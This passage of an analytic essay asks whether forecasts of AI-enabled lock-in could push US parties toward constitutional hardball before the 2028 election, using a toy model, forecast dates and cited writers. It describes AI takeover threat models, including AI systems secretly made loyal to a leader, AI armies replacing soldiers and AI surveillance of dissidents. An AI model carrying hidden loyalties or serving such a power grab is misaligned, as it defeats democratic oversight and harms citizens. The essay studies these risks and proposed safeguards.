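This is about what is feasible, not what is likely. It assumes that people learn to control AI systems reliably, which they cannot yet do. The million-year version also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution, and a party with a narrow majority in one country is far from having that support. But a party would not need a million years. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant group could begin by securing its position for a few decades and then keep extending the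 period, so there might never be a clear moment at which lock-in happened. This is closer to what a party might attempt, and its opponents would have more trouble recognizing it in time.

### Whom the writers fear

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think any group with firm preferences about the future might be tempted to lock them in, including libertarians who wanted to protect individual freedom forever. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry more specifically about small groups, or even one person, such as a head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI company. Such people could seize power if AI workers replaced the staff whose cooperation they now need, if they secretly made AI systems loyal to themselves, or if only they had access to the strongest systems. A head of state could use these advantages to dismantle checks and balances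 from within, which is the route closest to constitutional hardball.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published his own warning, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. He fears, from most to least, the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies, including by implication his own. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. He thinks autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, personalized propaganda and AI strategic advice could remove that limit. Democracies worry him because these tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards against using its army and spies on its own citizens. He does not say which party might do this.

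Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published *Against Against Handover* on his site Astral Codex Ten in October 2026. He argues that officials who secretly want to be tyrants cannot get away with it now because they need workers to run the economy and soldiers to run the army. Once AI can replace both, an elected president or a handful of officials could take over. He thinks dividing control would not help much, because if the president, the speaker of the House and the military chiefs all had to approve orders to an AI army, they could share power among themselves. The defenders of freedom would also have to win every time, because a would-be dictator "only needs to win once".

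That last phrase has the structure of last-chance rhetoric, but instead of calling for a rival's defeat, Alexander argues that the AI soldiers should be loyal to democracy rather than to any person. He calls the idea "Kemalist AI", after the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. The example points to a weakness in the proposal. American parties already disagree about whether strict voter ID rules protect elections or corrupt them, so they would also disagree about which definition of democracy the soldiers should defend, and whoever wrote that definition would entrench it.

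Preemption appears in these texts, but between states or sets of values. Amodei thinks each generation of AI may help to build the next, which could give the leader an advantage that others cannot close. He therefore wants to deny China advanced chips so that no authoritarian country reaches that point first. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that some lasting stability may be necessary to stop bad values from being locked in later. A frightened party could adapt either argument by putting its opponents in the place of China or the bad values. It would have to ignore a large difference, which is that parties, unlike countries, still have courts and an electorate above them.

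### What the forecast adds to the fear

In the toy model of two parties competing for office, q is the probability a party assigns to its opponent entrenching itself for good, and s is the probability that its own first strike would succeed. AI could raise q even if the party's view of its opponent's intentions stayed the same. A party that expected its rivals to tilt the rules in their favor for a few terms, as Fidesz did, might now expect them to stay in power permanently. In the model, a party certain of this would strike first if s were 9 percent, where it previously needed about 61 percent. Viktor Orbán's defeat was the best recent reason to believe that entrenchment is temporary, but someone who expects AI lock-in can dismiss it because it happened before AI could make entrenchment permanent.

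The same technology would make a party's own strike look more promising. If s rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the level of fear above which a party does better by striking falls from 0.73 to 0.24. A party that thinks its opponent has a 30 percent chance of entrenching itself would hold back when s is 0.2 and strike when s is 0.4, even though it has learned nothing new about its opponent.

The party in office would have the better chance of succeeding with a first strike, because it directs the army and the intelligence agencies and signs the government's contracts with AI companies. The party out of office would have more to fear but fewer means to act, so the party in office would have the weaker claim to be acting out of fear.

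A dated forecast of lock-in also makes one election matter more than the others. When elections stay fair, the difference between winning and losing the next one is a single term in office. Suppose there is some chance that the winner will be able to lock in power during the next term, and that if no one does so then, fair elections continue as before. The table shows the difference between winning and losing as a number of terms in office.

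| Chance that lock-in comes within reach next term | Stakes if either party would use it | Stakes if only the opponent would |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.45 |
| 25% | 3.25 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 3.25 |
| 100% | 10 | 5.5 |

The last column matters most for the cycle because it shows that a party with no wish to rule forever would still have 45 percent more at stake in the next election if it saw a one-in-ten chance that its opponent could and would do so. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a forecast of lock-in can change how much a party will risk even if it is unlikely to come true.

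A deadline also weakens the fear of retaliation, because it leaves the other side less time to retaliate. Suppose that tilting the election rules gains a party half a term's worth of office now, but the other side's retaliation takes away a tenth of a term's worth in every later term. If the party values each term at 0.9 of the one before, the later losses add up to 0.9 of a term, so it leaves the rules alone. If there is also a 20 percent chance in each term that someone locks in power and ends the contest, the later losses add up to only about 0.26 of a term, and the party gains by tilting the rules. In this example, tilting becomes worthwhile once the chance passes about 7 percent a term, even if the party has no idea who would lock in power.

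### Forecast dates and the 2028 election

Americans will elect Donald Trump's successor on 7 November 2028, and the winner will take office the following January. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation without human help, which would mean between January 2027 and January 2028. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months before the election. Both men run companies that raise money on such expectations, although they also see the work firsthand. Amodei allows that AI could advance much more slowly than he imagines and that powerful AI could be considerably further off.

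Other forecasts put the danger well after 2028. In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If the technology arrived in 2047, the 2028 presidential election would be the first of five before it, so it would not be the last chance. The question covered physical work as well as research, which is a higher bar than Amodei's. The researchers also answered before the advances of the next three years. The equivalent date in the previous year's survey was 2060, so the estimate moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The same researchers gave a 10 percent chance of reaching that level by 2027.

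An automated researcher alone would also not keep anyone in power. Someone would still have to build the drones, connect the surveillance systems and put both under the control of a few people. Amodei expects businesses to adopt AI more slowly than the technology improves, and budgets, procurement rules and lawyers could also slow adoption by armies and police forces. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not claim that highly stable institutions would be possible as soon as AGI exists.

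Different dates for lock-in would favor different kinds of hardball. If lock-in became possible in 2027, Trump's government would be the one able to do it, and a new district map for 2028 would come too late to stop it. The useful powers would be those of the Congress that takes office in January 2027, whose Democratic majorities in both houses can hold hearings and refuse funding. If lock-in became possible between 2029 and 2033, the 2028 election would decide who had the chance, so the incentive to tilt it would be strongest. If lock-in is decades away, a party has time to lose and recover several times. A strategist who wanted to use AI to justify breaking rules before 2028 would therefore need to forecast lock-in within a fairly narrow range of dates, or argue, as in the table, that a small chance of a very large loss is enough.

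Last-chance deadlines also tend to move, as Michael Anton's did from 2016 to 2020. A forecaster who expected lock-in by 2028 could say in 2029 that it would happen in the next term instead, and the prediction would still sound urgent. AI forecasts at least include intermediate steps that outsiders can check, such as whether AI systems do research without supervision.

### Whether anyone has made the argument

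A preliminary search found no politicians or party strategists who had used AI lock-in to justify hardball. It did not systematically cover speeches, podcasts, fundraising emails and state campaigns in the months around the midterms. It would probably have found a claim as prominent as Trump's posts about "the last Republican President", but it could easily have missed a congressional candidate's remark on a podcast. The result is weak evidence that the argument is rare now, but not that it will stay rare.

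The nearest example is *Into the darkness*, a blog post of 21 September by the philosopher Chris Bertram (2026). He fears that AI will be "a means of endless tyranny" even if humanity survives it. He lists right-wing politicians and parties that hold power or might take it, including Marine Le Pen, Nigel Farage, the AfD in Germany and Trump, and asks "what makes us think that it will ever be possible to remove them?" He concedes that this may be premature, because some institutions still stand in their way and individual leaders will die. His longer-term worry is that a government could read everyone's messages, use AI to spot people planning to resist, and arrest them first. Changes in a household's energy use could also reveal people hiding fugitives.

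Bertram's argument contains the fear that drives the cycle. He names the people to be feared, says their victory could be final and explains why. The surveillance he describes would also undercut the mass resistance that Sean Ingham thinks democracy depends on, because it would stop people from finding each other. But Bertram doesn't propose breaking any rules in response. He considers living off the land, decides that it would not work, and ends in "deep pessimism". A party that thinks its cause is hopeless has no reason to break the rules either. Some people who believe in AI lock-in may therefore withdraw from politics instead of fighting harder.

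His list is also open to the objection that people who expect a particular opponent to rule forever have often misjudged the opponent. Orbán would have belonged on it until voters removed him five months earlier. One of Bertram's readers replied that Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, had campaigned with far-right rhetoric but governed more like an ordinary conservative. Neither case refutes a warning about technology that does not exist yet.

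### Why the fear may not transfer

The warnings are mostly about small groups, and a small group can betray its own party. A leader with an AI army would not need senators, county chairs or campaign volunteers, which changes the calculation for everyone else in the party. Suppose s is 0.4, but senators expect that if their leader takes over for good, they will get only half of what a ruling party normally enjoys. The level of fear at which they would support a strike then rises from 0.24 to 0.79. With no fear of the other party, they would refuse even if success were certain, because half of permanent rule is worth 5 terms to them and fair competition is worth 5.5. Republican senators who kept the filibuster against Trump's wishes were similarly protecting their own influence.

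Partisans would become more cautious about their own party only if they saw it as a danger too, however, and many voters overlook their own party's violations. A Republican who worries about an AI-enabled president may think only of a Democratic one. The forecast could then increase fear of the other party without making partisans more cautious about their own.

Concern about AI also crosses party lines, at least for now. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a provision meant to keep states from regulating AI for years. That September Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to require federal testing of the most advanced systems. A Pew Research Center survey published in November 2025 found 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but Republicans, whose party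 then held the presidency, were more likely to trust the government to regulate it. People can share a worry about AI and still disagree deeply about who can be trusted with it, and the question of trust is the one that matters for lock-in. Amodei thinks alarmist voices in 2023 and 2024 helped polarize the subject of AI risk.

He also rejects the kind of reasoning that Anton used, writing that the belief that "No action is too extreme when the fate of humanity is at stake!" leads in practice to backlash. He prefers limited rules until the evidence supports stronger ones. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. For democracies, these include laws against AI-powered mass surveillance, perhaps a constitutional amendment, and oversight of autonomous weapons by branches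 of government other than the executive. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments and companies to forbid the use of AI for seizing power, check systems for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest ones among several institutions. These rules would restrain whoever governs, so they resemble David Pozen's anti-hardball more than a preemptive move against the other side.

Such rules would still affect the parties unequally at the start. If Congress limited presidential use of AI in 2027, the limit would restrain Trump first, and Republicans could treat it as an attack on him. Congress could answer that objection by delaying the limit until January 2029, since nobody yet knows which party will hold the presidency then. But on Amodei's timeline, the danger might arrive before the limit took effect. Forecasts that the danger will come soon therefore make a neutral bargain both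 more urgent and harder to reach.

AI might also make some bargains easier. Adam Przeworski objected to the idea of buying off a permanent loser because no contract can cover every case. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that rival groups could jointly design AI systems to interpret a compromise in new situations and enforce it. This would partly solve Przeworski's problem if both sides could verify that the systems would follow the deal. Parties now argue over ordinary voting machines, so that kind of trust looks a long way off.

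Forecasts of AI-enabled lock-in may add little to the cycle, most simply because politicians already predict permanent defeat without them, and a politician who already calls it certain cannot raise the odds. Immigration, new states and voting machines are also easier to explain in a speech than an AI that resists changes to its goals. In the experiment by Bor and Mazepus, blaming the other party barely changed support for an undemocratic law, and an accusation about future software seems unlikely to have a larger effect.

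AI could make more difference to people who check the argument. The usual forecasts are weakest in claiming that one side's win will be permanent, and a strategist or senator who knows their record has good reason to discount another warning that the next election will be the last. The AI version at least includes a reason why that record might no longer be a guide. It may persuade few people, but they could include the handful of senators whose refusal to abolish the filibuster has so far kept it in place.

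### What would count as evidence

The clearest sign that the forecasts had entered the cycle would be an officeholder or party strategist citing AI-enabled lock-in as the reason for a particular breach, such as ending the filibuster, adding justices or drawing a new map before 2028. The evidence would be stronger if that person had changed position. The forecast would probably have influenced a senator who had defended the 60-vote threshold and then abandoned it, citing the risk that the next president might control an AI army, but it would have had very little influence on someone who had wanted to abolish the filibuster for years and added AI to the list of reasons.

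Republicans could treat a Democratic memo about beating them in the AI race as evidence of a plan, as happened with James Carville's advice, and Democrats could do the same with a Republican memo. Surveys could ask partisans whether the other side would use AI to stay in power, and test whether those who say yes are more willing to break rules first. An experiment like the one by Braley and colleagues could then correct or strengthen that belief and measure the effect. Experiments should test warnings aimed at the other party separately from general ones, because the megastudy's general video about democratic collapse had mixed effects.

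Bipartisan bills limiting any president's use of AI for surveillance or policing would be evidence that the forecasts encourage insurance instead of preemption, especially if members of the president's own party voted for them. A politician who warns about AI lock-in, however alarmingly, shows no sign of feeding the cycle if he supports such limits, but does if he asks only for his own party to control the technology.
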